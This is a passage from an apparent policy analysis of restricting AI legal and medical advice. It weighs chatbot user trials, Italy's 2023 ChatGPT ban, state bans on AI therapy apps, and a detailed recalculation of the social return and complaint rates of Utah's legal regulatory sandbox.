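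| Cohen-Sasson | Court outcomes, flagged against unflagged complaints | Unknown, late 2022 to 2025 | More dismissals, no clear difference in wins |
| Shah and Levy | Court outcomes, before and after ChatGPT | Unknown, late 2022 to 2025 | Similar mix of outcomes, many more cases |

### Do newer models make the older failures irrelevant?

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their paper in 2026. AI companies release models faster than researchers can run and publish user trials, so a published trial will usually have tested a product that many people have stopped using. Defenders of AI advice can reasonably say that results from GPT-4o's users are weak evidence about the users of today's models.

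This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to naming the condition. The 2024 models were already right 94.9 percent of the time when they had the full facts, so better medical knowledge could add only about five points. Suppose a newer model drew out symptoms well enough to name a relevant condition in 95 percent of conversations, but users still included only half of those conditions in their final answers. About 48 percent of users would then name a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot.

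The argument is stronger for choosing a course of action, which probably matters more to a patient's health. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3 percent of the time, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 64.7 percent of the time. A model that more accurately identified when someone should go to hospital could help users directly.

Critics reply that although the models have improved, people are probably no better at describing a headache than they were in 2024. But how much people leave out depends partly on the assistant. Google got better answers from ordinary users by changing the assistant's instructions, and Microsoft's results suggest that newer models are good at deciding what to ask. Fewer users would probably go wrong at the last step, too, if the assistant gave one clear recommendation instead of two guesses. Neither higher exam scores nor the 2024 trial can show whether current assistants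 do this well enough.

So a regulator shouldn't put the 34.5 percent figure into an estimate for a 2026 product. The more durable finding is that the usual substitutes for human users predicted their performance poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, and a model sometimes scored above 80 percent on a topic where its users scored below 20 percent. They also had chatbots play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. A developer who says a new model has solved the problem should be able to show it in tests with human users.

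Evidence from court outcomes also goes out of date, and researchers can't correct for the delay. Cohen-Sasson could count only finished cases, which over-represents older ones, and the complaints don't record which AI model wrote them.

### What a regulator can infer about gain and harm

The British trial's best estimate is that the chatbots of 2024 gave people with common symptoms no benefit over what they would have done anyway. The loss formula needs this average effect, but the estimate is imprecise. With 600 answers per group, about 43 percent of them correct, the margin of error on the difference between a chatbot and the control group is 5 to 6 percentage points. If a wrong choice cost $2,000, as a harm does in the invented legal example, a difference of 5 points would be worth $100 per user in either direction, compared with the $56 per person that the ban cost in that example. So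 a ban could do substantial good or substantial harm even when a trial finds no difference.

Applying the result to law would be a guess. Legal users may leave out fewer facts, because a tenant can photograph her notice and upload it, while a patient has to describe a headache. But a patient knows where it hurts, and many people with legal problems don't know that the law is involved.

Court records give a rough minimum for what AI-assisted lawsuits would have to win to benefit plaintiffs financially. The federal filing fee is $405, and courts waived it for 27.3 percent of the plaintiffs whose complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged, so the average plaintiff paid about $294. If 23 percent of them settle and almost none win at trial, people whom AI prompted to sue would need an average settlement of about $1,280 ($294 ÷ 0.23) to recover their fees, not counting their time. The published figures don't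 include settlement amounts. They do suggest that these plaintiffs are not especially poor, since fee waivers were about as common among flagged complaints as among others, and the share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release.

The harm rate is harder still to estimate because the British trial, like the trials of lawyers, shows only a net effect. If chatbots left the share of right choices unchanged at 43 percent, they could have led anywhere from none to 43 of every 100 people to choose wrongly when they would otherwise have chosen right. A regulator therefore can't use this trial to determine whether the harm rate is above or below a break-even rate such as 6.5 percent.

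## What people do when a source of advice is closed

In the British trial, people without a chatbot did no worse than people with one, and most of them used a search engine or what they already knew. The tenant with the overstated notice might have less to fall back on. If her state bars AI assistants from giving legal advice, she could pay a lawyer, call legal aid, search the web, ask her sister, or find a general chatbot that answers despite the rule. She could also do nothing and miss the deadline. Using the loss formula requires knowing what share of people would take each route.

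These shares can vary a lot. Among people who weren't offered representation, 4 percent found a lawyer in the New York trial, while probably about 39 percent found a representative in the Boston unemployment trial. The table applies both rates to the invented example, in which 20 percent of users evade the ban.

| Share who find other help | Share who get nothing | Average outcome under the ban | Cost of the ban |
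| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (New York) | 76% | $32 | $880,000 |
| 20% (original example) | 60% | $64 | $560,000 |
| 39% (Boston) | 41% | $102 | $180,000 |

The loss from the ban is almost five times as large at the New York rate as at the Boston rate. The New York count leaves out tenants who found help from someone other than a lawyer. But everyone in both trials wanted representation, and people who type a question into a chatbot may not try as hard to get help from a person.

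### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. The ban was sudden and covered a whole country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. They mostly studied programmers, because GitHub, a site where people store and share code, keeps a public record of what its users do each day.

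Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four workdays before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Italian users with newer accounts became slightly more productive, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

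An index of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, jumped by 52.2 points in Italy on the first workday of the ban and averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. Bocconi University mentions reports of a 400 percent surge in VPN downloads, but the number of people this represents is unknown without the number of downloads before the ban. Many Italians clearly looked for a way around the ban, but it is unknown how many found one.

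*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of this paper, reported that developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 version replaced it and is the better one to cite.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, did find a loss. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. These averages include developers who never used ChatGPT, so the losses among its users were probably larger. If half the developers used it, for example, the productivity loss per user would be about 13 percent.

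Beginners gained from the ban in the four-day study but lost the most productivity in the longer one. Four days is a very short time in software development, so I put more weight on the longer study. Bonabi and colleagues also argue that VPNs and rival chatbots made little difference to their results. If so, most people who lost ChatGPT ended up with somewhat worse help, such as GitHub's own coding assistant, which stayed available.

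Programmers are unusual, though, because they know how to evade a block and can test an answer by running the code, which a tenant can't do with legal advice.

### When other assistants stay open

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished and ran it on scientific preprints. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7 percent higher in the blocked countries. Among Asian countries where English isn't an official language, use was also higher in the blocked ones.

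Blocking presumably didn't make scientists use ChatGPT more. Scientists in the blocked countries may have wanted more help with their English. Still, the block clearly didn't stop people with a strong motive and good technical skills from getting the same help they would have had without it.

People without those skills may try another assistant. When ChatGPT went down on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek rose by 109 percent and searches for Claude by 95 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). An outage lasts hours, and people who search for an assistant don't always switch to it, but if a rule closes one company's assistant, many of its users will probably move to a competitor's.

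If a rule closed every AI assistant, many users would go back to search engines. PPC Land describes a study of ChatGPT's search feature, which OpenAI released in stages, starting with paying subscribers. Households that gained access made 3.14 fewer ordinary searches a week, a fall of 9.4 percent. The result suggests that people treat ChatGPT's search feature and ordinary search engines as partial substitutes, though closing the feature might not bring all of those searches back.

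### When the state restricts human helpers

The clearest evidence about where people go comes from nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training. Some US states grant them full practice authority, which lets them treat patients without a doctor's oversight. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* compares trends in states that adopted full practice authority with trends in other states. Adoption increased visits led by nurse practitioners and reduced non-urgent visits to emergency departments.

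Under the stricter rule, some patients took minor problems to an emergency department. They got help, but it was slow and expensive, and hospitals and insurers bore part of the cost. An analyst who assumed those patients got nothing would overstate their loss and miss the cost to others.

*Practice pathways, education, and regulation influencing nurse practitioners' decision*, a literature review, found that most studies link full authority to better access to primary care, particularly in poor and rural areas. One study found no link between state rules and the use of nurse practitioners. Nurse practitioners are trained and licensed, so these studies show how patients move between sources of care, but not whether AI advice is good enough to replace one of those sources.

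Washington's limited licence legal technician programme, which let non-lawyers sell family law help, is a closer parallel to legal advice but a much worse experiment. In June 2020 the Washington Supreme Court (2020) voted to close the programme, citing its cost and the small number of people interested in joining. The court also rejected a request to let technicians work in more areas of law. A technician on the programme's board told the ABA Journal that many paralegals had no interest in family law and would have applied if other areas had been open.

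A state can permit a new kind of adviser and still get very few of them, partly because the training puts people off, as it did in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Sunset for Washington Access to Justice Program Stuns Students* describes a 58-year-old student who still had two classes, her exams and 3,000 hours of work experience to complete when she learned the program was closing.

Nobody could obtain a new licence as a Limited License Legal Technician in Washington State after 31 July 2023, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Decision to Sunset LLLT Program*. The closure applied to new entrants, so clients did not all lose their technicians on one day, and researchers have no sharp before and after to compare. Solomon and Smith's *The Surprising Success of Washington State's Limited License Legal Technician Program* concludes from interviews with people involved that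 technicians had served many clients who would otherwise have represented themselves. This suggests that the main alternative was no professional help at all, but it is a judgment about past clients, and nobody seems to have traced the people whom later technicians would have served.

### Why careful specialist tools may close first

Restrictions on AI advice are easiest to apply to products that advertise the advice. Nevada's law on AI mental health care, as DLA Piper (2025) summarises it, covers systems programmed to provide services that would count as professional care if a person provided them. A therapy app fits that description, but a general assistant that will discuss depression among many other subjects arguably doesn't.

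Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported how two companies responded after Illinois passed a similar ban. The therapy app Ash blocked users in the state and showed them a message complaining that the law did not restrict general chatbots. Earkick stayed available in the state but changed its website's description of its cartoon panda chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". ChatGPT remained available to both companies' users.

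The same could happen in law. A tenants' charity that builds an eviction assistant has to tell tenants what it does, so prosecutors can find out too. The charity has a local address and probably can't afford a lawsuit. A general assistant may answer far more eviction questions, but these are scattered among its other conversations, and its owner can afford lawyers and lobbyists. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some key products.

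General assistants also face legal action. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Scribner (2026) points out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that OpenAI might respond by changing or withdrawing some services only in Florida.

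A specialist tool isn't necessarily better than a general assistant. Earkick's chief executive told Shastri that the app was never designed to prevent suicide, and a general assistant may run on a newer and more capable model. Suppose a state closes a specialist tool worth an average of $120 to each user. If 70 percent of its users switch to a general assistant worth $60 and the rest get nothing, the closure costs users an average of $120 − (0.70 × $60) = $78 each. If the general assistant is worth $180, users gain an average of $6 each, because 0.70 × $180 = $126. A regulator needs to test both products on the same users to know which case applies.

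### Whether restrictions lead to safer products

Supporters of restriction expect companies to adapt. If software can't give advice alone, a company can have a licensed professional review its advice or send users to one. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, from the University of Illinois Institute of Government and Public Affairs, the legal scholar says that without safeguards and oversight, the risks of mental health chatbots outweigh the benefits, and that federal regulators don't cover chatbots sold as wellness tools. State law may then be the only pressure on companies to adapt.

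There are some signs of adaptation:

- Grow Therapy, a company with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, offers clients an AI coach between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes how humans oversaw 352,649 of its conversations.
- *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, turns Illinois's prohibitions into automatic failures. A system that tells a user "this sounds like depression" scores zero, however good the rest of its answers are.
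- OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, while states were pushing for protections for minors.

*InvisibleBench* shows most directly that a law changed what developers test for, but it measures compliance with the law, and a user with depression might be better off hearing the word "depression". Grow Therapy's coach serves people who already have a therapist, so it doesn't replace what people without a therapist lose. OpenAI might have released its teen version without a new law.

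An outright ban also gives companies little reason to make their products safer, because a safer product is still illegal. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist who leads research on a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth College, told Shastri that Illinois offered no clear way to submit evidence that an app is safe and effective. A rule that lets a product stay on the market if its maker can show good results would keep the incentive to improve safety that supporters of restriction are counting on.

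AI assistants already refer many users to humans. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 25.3 percent of participants had sought medical care because an AI tool recommended it, and 22.3 percent had postponed a visit because one reassured them. If those answers are accurate, closing the assistants would have prevented about as many referrals as delays. The survey can't show which of the delayed visits were necessary.

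### Estimating the shares before a closure

A state that hasn't yet restricted AI advice can start by surveying the people who use it. West Health and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days, 84 percent still saw a provider, while 14 percent had skipped seeing one because of what the AI told them. Under a ban, most of that 14 percent would presumably go back to seeing a provider.

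Fourteen percent used AI because they couldn't afford a visit, and 16 percent because they couldn't reach a provider. People could give more than one reason, so between 16 and 30 percent faced at least one of these barriers. They are the most likely to turn to a search engine or go without advice if AI is restricted.

*Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* reports that 285 of 2,460 adults (11.6 percent) had deferred or cancelled care because of AI advice. Only 1,525 of those surveyed had ever used AI for health advice, so the share among users is 18.7 percent. The sample is a poor guide to the general public because a third were students and 29 percent worked in technology.

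The choice of sample can reverse the conclusion about whether people could turn to a human if AI advice were restricted. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 52.8 percent of a small group who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis had never tried a helpline. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 82 percent of the users surveyed were in psychological treatment or had been. An analyst who saw only the first survey would expect most people to have no human alternative, while one who saw only the second would expect most to know a therapist. People are also poor at predicting what they would do under a rule they haven't experienced, so it's better to ask what they tried the last time they had a problem.

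Because states have passed their laws at different times, researchers could study the effects of a ban without relying on predictions. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy in 2025, and Ruder's list had grown to seven states by November 2026. Researchers could compare the change in chatbot use in those states with the change elsewhere, using the same method as the nurse practitioner study. No published study seems to have done this yet, and existing surveys are too small. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a national survey, found that 19.2 percent of adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 19 to 15 percent, researchers would need about 2,900 respondents in the ban states before the laws, 2,900 afterwards, and the same numbers in other states. KFF's 2026 health poll interviewed 1,343 adults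 nationwide, of whom perhaps 130 would live in the seven states.

The survey would also need a question about which chatbot people used. If everyone who used Ash switched to ChatGPT, the share of people using a chatbot would not change.

Waiting lists may be the cheapest method for legal advice. Legal aid offices already record the people they turn away, so a state could pay interviewers to call a random sample three months later and ask who helped them and how the case ended. An office could also offer an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of the people it turns away, which would measure both the assistant's effect and the value of the alternatives in one study. The results would apply only to people who had asked for help.

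## What Utah's sandbox shows about benefits

In August 2020 Utah's supreme court opened the first legal regulatory sandbox in the United States, a programme that lets approved providers work outside the normal rules while reporting data to a regulator. By July 2023 those providers had served about 24,000 people. An evaluation published in May 2026 estimated that the sandbox had produced $1.17 to $1.71 of social value for every dollar spent running it.

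That ratio is a social return on investment (SROI), the estimated money value of a programme's outcomes divided by the estimated value of its inputs. About half or more of the value comes from savings for people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The estimate includes little value for helping people who would otherwise have had no help, though they stand to lose the most when a state closes a source of advice.

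### From application to audit

The sandbox can waive the ban on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) and Rule 5.4 of the lawyers' conduct rules, which stops nonlawyers from owning law firms or sharing lawyers' fees.

According to *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), a provider that wants to join the sandbox applies to the state's Office of Legal Services Innovation. It explains its services, names the rules it wants waived and assesses the risk it poses to customers. The office checks the backgrounds and credit of the provider's owners and funders. A volunteer committee, mostly lawyers, then votes on the application, and the Utah Supreme Court makes the final decision. As of June 2024, the court had never rejected a provider that the committee recommended.

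The rules that follow depend on how much a lawyer is involved:

| Level | Who gives the help | Reports to the office | Other checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Utah lawyers, in a business that nonlawyers own, fund or share fees with | Every three months | None routinely |
| Moderate | Nonlawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing quality | Monthly | Audit if the court asks for one |
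| High | Nonlawyers or software, with little or no lawyer involvement | Monthly | Assessment before launch, audit after 20 to 30 closed files |

Officials first called these "risk" levels and later renamed them "innovation" levels because that sounded less negative. An AI assistant that answered a tenant's questions with no lawyer checking its work would be at the high level. The court approved only one provider at that level, and that provider withdrew without serving anyone.

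For every service, a provider must report what the customer asked for and received, the price, any complaint and the legal outcome. In an audit, two lawyers independently review 20 anonymised files.

The sandbox follows a model that IAALS, the legal reform institute behind the evaluation, published in 2019. The model's list of consumer harms included a person who "does not engage with the legal services market at all", but Utah left that harm off its list. Under the model, a result was bad if the customer did worse than they would have with the next best alternative, whereas Utah asked only whether the result was inaccurate or inappropriate. Utah did adopt a principle that the regulator should judge risk against the legal help people can currently get, but its list of harms gives the regulator no reason to count people who get no help.

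### How the sandbox grew and then shrank

The court planned a two-year pilot but extended it to seven years in May 2021, so it ends in 2027. The number of approved providers rose from 11 in October 2020 to 51 in January 2024.

By then the court had begun to narrow the programme. In March 2023 it required providers to show that they would reach people underserved by the legal market, introduced fees, and moved most of the administration to the Utah State Bar. In September 2024 it required providers to reach underserved people in Utah specifically, and ordered approved providers that could not do so to leave. The court's reason was that low-level providers were taking up too much of the office's time. It also excluded for-profit companies that offer immigration services.

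*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) reports 39 providers in Utah's sandbox in 2022 and 11 on 30 April 2025. Over the same period, the number of businesses in Arizona's programme rose from 19 to 136. Arizona lets nonlawyers own law firms but does not waive the rules against unauthorised practice of law for them. The drop in Utah mostly reflects the court's decisions about whom to admit, so it isn't evidence that customers stopped wanting the services.

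A fee change in February 2025 may discourage small providers. The annual fee changed from $250 plus 0.5 percent of revenue from sandbox services to a flat $5,000, an increase for any provider with less than $950,000 in sandbox revenue ($4,750 ÷ 0.005). A provider with $20,000 in sandbox revenue would have paid $350 under the old fee.

### Who the sandbox served

Cornett and colleagues report in the evaluation that providers had delivered 612 services by February 2021 and 76,216 by January 2024. The number of people served was smaller, since by July 2023 providers had delivered 60,798 services to about 24,000 people, or roughly 2.5 each.

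Business matters were among the three most common types of service in every month with data. End-of-life planning, such as wills, ranked first in 15 of the first 18 months and then fell to fourth. From late 2022, military and immigration matters took second and third place. Housing never ranked above fifth and did not appear in the rankings after August 2022. The monthly reports generally listed only the five to seven most common subjects, so some tenants may still have received help after that.

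The sandbox therefore provides little evidence about people like the tenant with the overstated notice. The court also later closed immigration, the second most common subject in the latest rankings, to for-profit providers.

About 79 percent of the services came from the reporting category for lawyers. This category includes lawyers' employees and also software that completes legal documents with a lawyer's involvement. The other 21 percent came from a category that combines human nonlawyers with other kinds of software. (The published count for this category, 13,932, leaves 2,000 services unaccounted for. It is probably a misprint for 15,932, which fits both the total and the percentage.)

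It is impossible to tell from these figures how many people got help from software. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads*, an interview with Engstrom and colleagues, says that the sandbox has not attracted the kinds of technology regulators may have hoped for. The sandbox is much better evidence about lawyers working for nonlawyer-owned businesses than about AI assistants.

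### Rebuilding the estimate

Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2026) published the SROI analysis as the final part of the evaluation. It covers August 2020 to July 2023, which they count as 2.92 years.

| Item | Calculation | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office running costs | $384,000 a year | $1,121,280 | $1,121,280 |
| Justices' time | 2–5% of five salaries of $224,050 | $65,423 | $163,557 |
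| Court staff time | 5–10% of one post | $7,884 | $19,856 |
| Committee's volunteer time | 5–10% of five lawyers' time | $75,190 | $229,220 |
| **Total inputs** | | **$1,269,777** | **$1,533,913** |
| Lawyers' fees saved | 10,944–12,160 services × $88–98 | $963,072 | $1,191,680 |
| Indirect costs avoided | 6,912–8,069 people × $46–92 | $317,952 | $742,348 |
| Court time | 0.2–0.6% of the pay of judges, staff and court lawyers | $204,002 | $681,733 |
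| **Total outcomes** | | **$1,485,026** | **$2,615,761** |
| **Ratio** | Outcomes ÷ inputs | **1.17** | **1.71** |

One passage of the analysis puts the court time at $250,000 to $910,000, but the published ratio uses the smaller figures shown here.

To estimate the fees saved, Cornett and colleagues started from the HiiL and IAALS survey, in which people took their most serious legal problem to a lawyer about 23 percent of the time. They lowered this to 18–20 percent because people are less likely to hire a lawyer for smaller problems. They applied that share to all 60,798 services and assumed that each service in that share replaced one hour of a lawyer's time. Utah lawyers charged an average of $250 to $260 an hour and a sandbox service cost an average of $162, so the customer saved $88 to $98 on each one.

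They assumed that the other 80–82 percent of customers would have represented themselves, and estimated that 36–41 percent of that group would have suffered some ill effect from their legal problem, such as missed work, childcare costs or stress. They credited the sandbox with saving each of those people $46 to $92, which is 0.05 to 0.10 percent of the median household income in Utah. They counted no savings for the remaining 59–64 percent.

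The court figure comes from a longer series of estimates. Cornett and colleagues assumed that 38–49 percent of customers' problems would have involved a court, and that customers would have had no lawyer in 80–82 percent of those. This gives 7,296 to 9,643 problems, or 1.7 to 2.9 percent of Utah's civil and family cases. They then calculated the share of the courts' payroll that goes to that many cases.

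### Why the authors chose cautious numbers

Cornett and colleagues say they made most of these choices to avoid overstating the benefit. Many legal jobs take a lawyer more than an hour, so one hour is a low estimate. They halved the share of problems that might reach court because they had no data on it. They found little research on what people spend on childcare or travel during a legal dispute, but thought leaving those costs out would be a worse error than guessing low. Their lower figure of $46 is a little less than a day's pay at the minimum wage.

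They left out effects they could not link to the sandbox or value reliably, such as fairer procedures, steadier employment and better health. They also expected a new programme to score poorly at first, because start-up costs come early and benefits build up over time. On that view, any ratio above 1 after three years is promising.

These are reasonable arguments that the true benefit is larger. IAALS designed the model Utah adopted, so it has some stake in the sandbox's success, but Cornett and colleagues show every assumption, so anyone can change one and redo the calculation.

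### Testing the ratio

The published range comes from dividing low outcomes by low inputs and high outcomes by high inputs. There is no reason to pair them this way, because the time the justices spent on the sandbox does not affect what a Utah lawyer charges. Dividing low outcomes by high inputs gives a ratio of 0.97, meaning that the sandbox cost slightly more than it produced, and dividing high outcomes by low inputs gives 2.06.

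The table keeps the published pairing and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (published) | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| Leave out court time | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 1% of customers lose $2,000 each | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Each service replaces 40 minutes of a lawyer's time | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Each service replaces two hours | 3.32 | 3.77 |

Cornett and colleagues say that the court figure doesn't represent actual savings. It is the value of all the time that courts would typically spend on these cases, so it would equal the savings only if help from a provider eliminated all of that time. Help might eliminate only some of it, or add to it. In the New York trial, the offer of a lawyer made cases last longer.

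The analysis does not subtract any losses to customers who got bad advice. Its low estimate of outcomes exceeds its low estimate of inputs by only $215,249. That surplus would have disappeared if 108 of the 24,000 customers, fewer than one in 200, had each lost $2,000, and nobody knows whether that many did.

The assumption about lawyers' time matters most. At $250 an hour, the $162 a customer paid would buy 39 minutes, so a service that replaced less than that would have saved nothing, while one that replaced two hours would have saved $338. The evaluation has no data on how long a lawyer would have taken, and the average price covers services that need very different amounts of work, such as a simple will and a business contract.

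The inputs also exclude everything the providers spent. In 2023 IAALS surveyed 90 current, former and would-be providers and asked about their investments, partly for use in the SROI analysis, and 35 responded. Cornett and colleagues left these costs out, explaining that they wanted to measure the return on the court's own investment and that including providers would turn the analysis into a study of individual businesses.

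That is a legitimate question for a court deciding whether to keep paying for the programme, but for society as a whole, the cost of providing the service also matters. If a provider spends $200 on a service that it sells for $162, and its investors cover the difference, replacing a lawyer who charges $250 saves society $50 rather than $88. Some of the customer's saving may also be a transfer from the lawyer who would otherwise have earned the fee.

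### Cheaper help counts for more than first help

Savings by people who would have hired a lawyer make up 65 percent of the low estimate and 46 percent of the high one, although these people are at most a fifth of the customers. That works out at about $223 to $248 for each of them. The people who would have had no lawyer average only $17 to $38 each, even counting those who get no credit. (Court time adds a little more for this group, but the benefit goes to the courts.)

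The result depends strongly on how many customers would otherwise have hired a lawyer. If all of them would have, the ratio would rise to about 4, even though the sandbox would only be giving discounts to people who already had access to help. If none of them would have, the sandbox would be reaching exactly the people the court wanted it to reach, but the ratio would fall to between 0.51 and 1.13.

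| Without the sandbox, customers would have | Fees saved | Indirect costs avoided | Court time | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hired a lawyer | $5.35–5.96 million | $0 | $0 | 3.9–4.2 |
| All gone without one | $0 | $0.40–0.91 million | $0.26–0.83 million | 0.51–1.13 |

So an official who used this method to choose between providers would favour those whose customers could already afford a lawyer, which is the opposite of the court's policy since 2023.

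Cornett and colleagues subtract the $162 price per service when they calculate what people saved by not hiring a lawyer, but not for people who would otherwise have gone without help. At 2.5 services each, those customers paid an average of about $410. Subtracting their fees would turn the low estimate of outcomes into a loss of about $6.4 million.

That figure isn't credible, because about 19,000 people probably didn't pay $410 each for something worth $17. They paid for things like a valid will, a business contract or help with an immigration application, and the method assigns almost no value to these. The price they paid doesn't prove they got their money's worth either, since clients often can't judge legal advice when they buy it.

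A modest effect on legal outcomes would matter more than most of the other assumptions. If one in 20 of the 19,200 people who would otherwise have gone without help ended up $1,000 better off after paying for it, that would add $960,000, about as much as the low estimate of all the lawyers' fees saved. The low ratio would rise from 1.17 to 1.93. But the evaluation has no evidence on whether the actual share is one in 20, one in five or zero.

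### Data that would measure the missing benefit

Utah's justices wrote in a March 2023 letter, quoted by Cornett and colleagues, that there was "very little data on whether and how these reforms may be benefitting consumers". The court then required providers to ask every customer, at the end of the service, how likely they were to recommend it and how they had benefited.

Those answers come too early to show the outcome. A tenant might give her provider ten out of ten on the day she files her answer to the eviction claim and lose her home a month later. A survey six months afterwards could record how the problem ended, what it cost and what other help the client had tried. It could also replace the 23 percent figure, which describes Americans in general. People who sought out and paid for a legal service are probably more likely than average to have hired a lawyer otherwise, and the published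 ratio depends heavily on how many would have.

Case results should be easier to collect, since providers must already report a legal outcome for every service. The monthly reports that the office published until January 2024 covered applications, services and complaints, but not outcomes, and the SROI analysis doesn't use outcomes either. For eviction, debt and family cases, the state could match customers to court files and check whether they met their deadlines and what the judge ordered. A mistake in a will may not come to light until the customer dies, so lawyers could instead check a random sample of wills for errors.

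Without a comparison group, even good outcome data would not show what the sandbox added. A provider with more applicants than it can serve could choose clients by lottery, as the legal aid projects in New York and Boston did. The court may also have created a comparison group by accident when it pushed providers out. People who contacted a provider just before it stopped taking customers probably resemble people who contacted it just after. If the providers kept records of those enquiries, researchers could still find out how both groups fared.

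Such a study could confirm a large benefit but not a small one. The court's inputs cost $53 to $64 per customer, so the sandbox's benefits exceed the court's costs if the average customer gains more than that after paying the provider. But legal outcomes vary a lot. If their standard deviation were $2,000, a trial would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of $60, compared with about 250 for a gain of $500.

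Utah has little time left to collect this evidence. A committee that must evaluate the sandbox and recommend reforms sent the justices an interim report in February 2026, according to papers from the Utah Supreme Court (2026). In September the committee's group on AI and legal technology was still discussing a draft, a Utah Supreme Court agenda shows. IAALS plans to publish its final evaluation after the pilot ends in 2027, which may be too late to inform the court's decision on what should replace the pilot.

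## What complaint data show about harm

By January 2024, clients of Utah's sandbox had made nine complaints that the regulator linked to harm, out of 76,216 services, or one for every 8,468. This rate understates harm if some harmed clients did not complain. If one in ten complained, harm occurred in about 0.12 percent of services, and if one in a thousand did, it occurred in about 12 percent. Nobody seems to have measured what share of harmed clients complain.

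### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Utah's sandbox regulator, the Office of Legal Services Innovation, counts three kinds of harm to a client:

- **A wrong legal result.** The client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate outcome, such as losing an eviction case she should have won.
- **Rights not exercised.** The client fails to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, such as never raising the defence that a notice overstated her debt.
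- **An unnecessary purchase.** The client buys a legal service that she didn't need or that didn't fit her problem.

The 2019 model that Utah adapted also counted overpaying for a service as a harm, but IAALS notes that Utah has no equivalent. Utah would therefore not count it as a harm if a client paid three times the going rate for a sound will.

A client can complain to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation through a web form, or to the provider, which must include complaints in its regular reports. The office's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns that the office won't help resolve an individual complaint and may pass the client's information to the provider, so someone who wants her money back has little reason to fill it in.

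When a complaint arrives, the office puts the provider on "watch" and assesses whether one of the three harms probably occurred. If so, it asks the provider for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the office issues a warning, gives the provider a chance to correct the problem and investigates further. It recommends enforcement, which can end in suspension or removal from the sandbox, only when it confirms harm. The provider may keep serving clients while on watch or under warning.

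The published count of harm-related complaints covers those the office linked to a defined harm, whether or not it confirmed the harm. Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2022 that six of the first 11 complaints related to a potential harm, while the other five concerned matters such as a provider's tone. The office decided that the providers had resolved all 11 satisfactorily. Some of the nine complaints may therefore involve no real harm, so the count can be too high as well as too low.

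### Errors in the published rates

Cornett and colleagues report 14 complaints by January 2024, including the nine linked to harm. They give three rates, and only one of them is right:

- **One harm-related complaint per 8,468 services** is correct, because 76,216 ÷ 9 = 8,468.
- **One complaint of any kind per 4,011 services** doesn't match the count. With 14 complaints, the rate is one in 5,444. A rate of one in 4,011 implies 19 complaints.
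- **Complaints about "less than 0.01%" of services** is too low on any count. Fourteen complaints are 0.018 percent of services, nine are 0.012 percent and 19 would be 0.025 percent.

The first two rates come from the office's report for January 2024. The office may have counted the five complaints unrelated to harm twice (14 + 5 = 19), or the true total may have been 19. This is now harder to check because the office took its monthly reports off its website in early 2025 without giving a reason.

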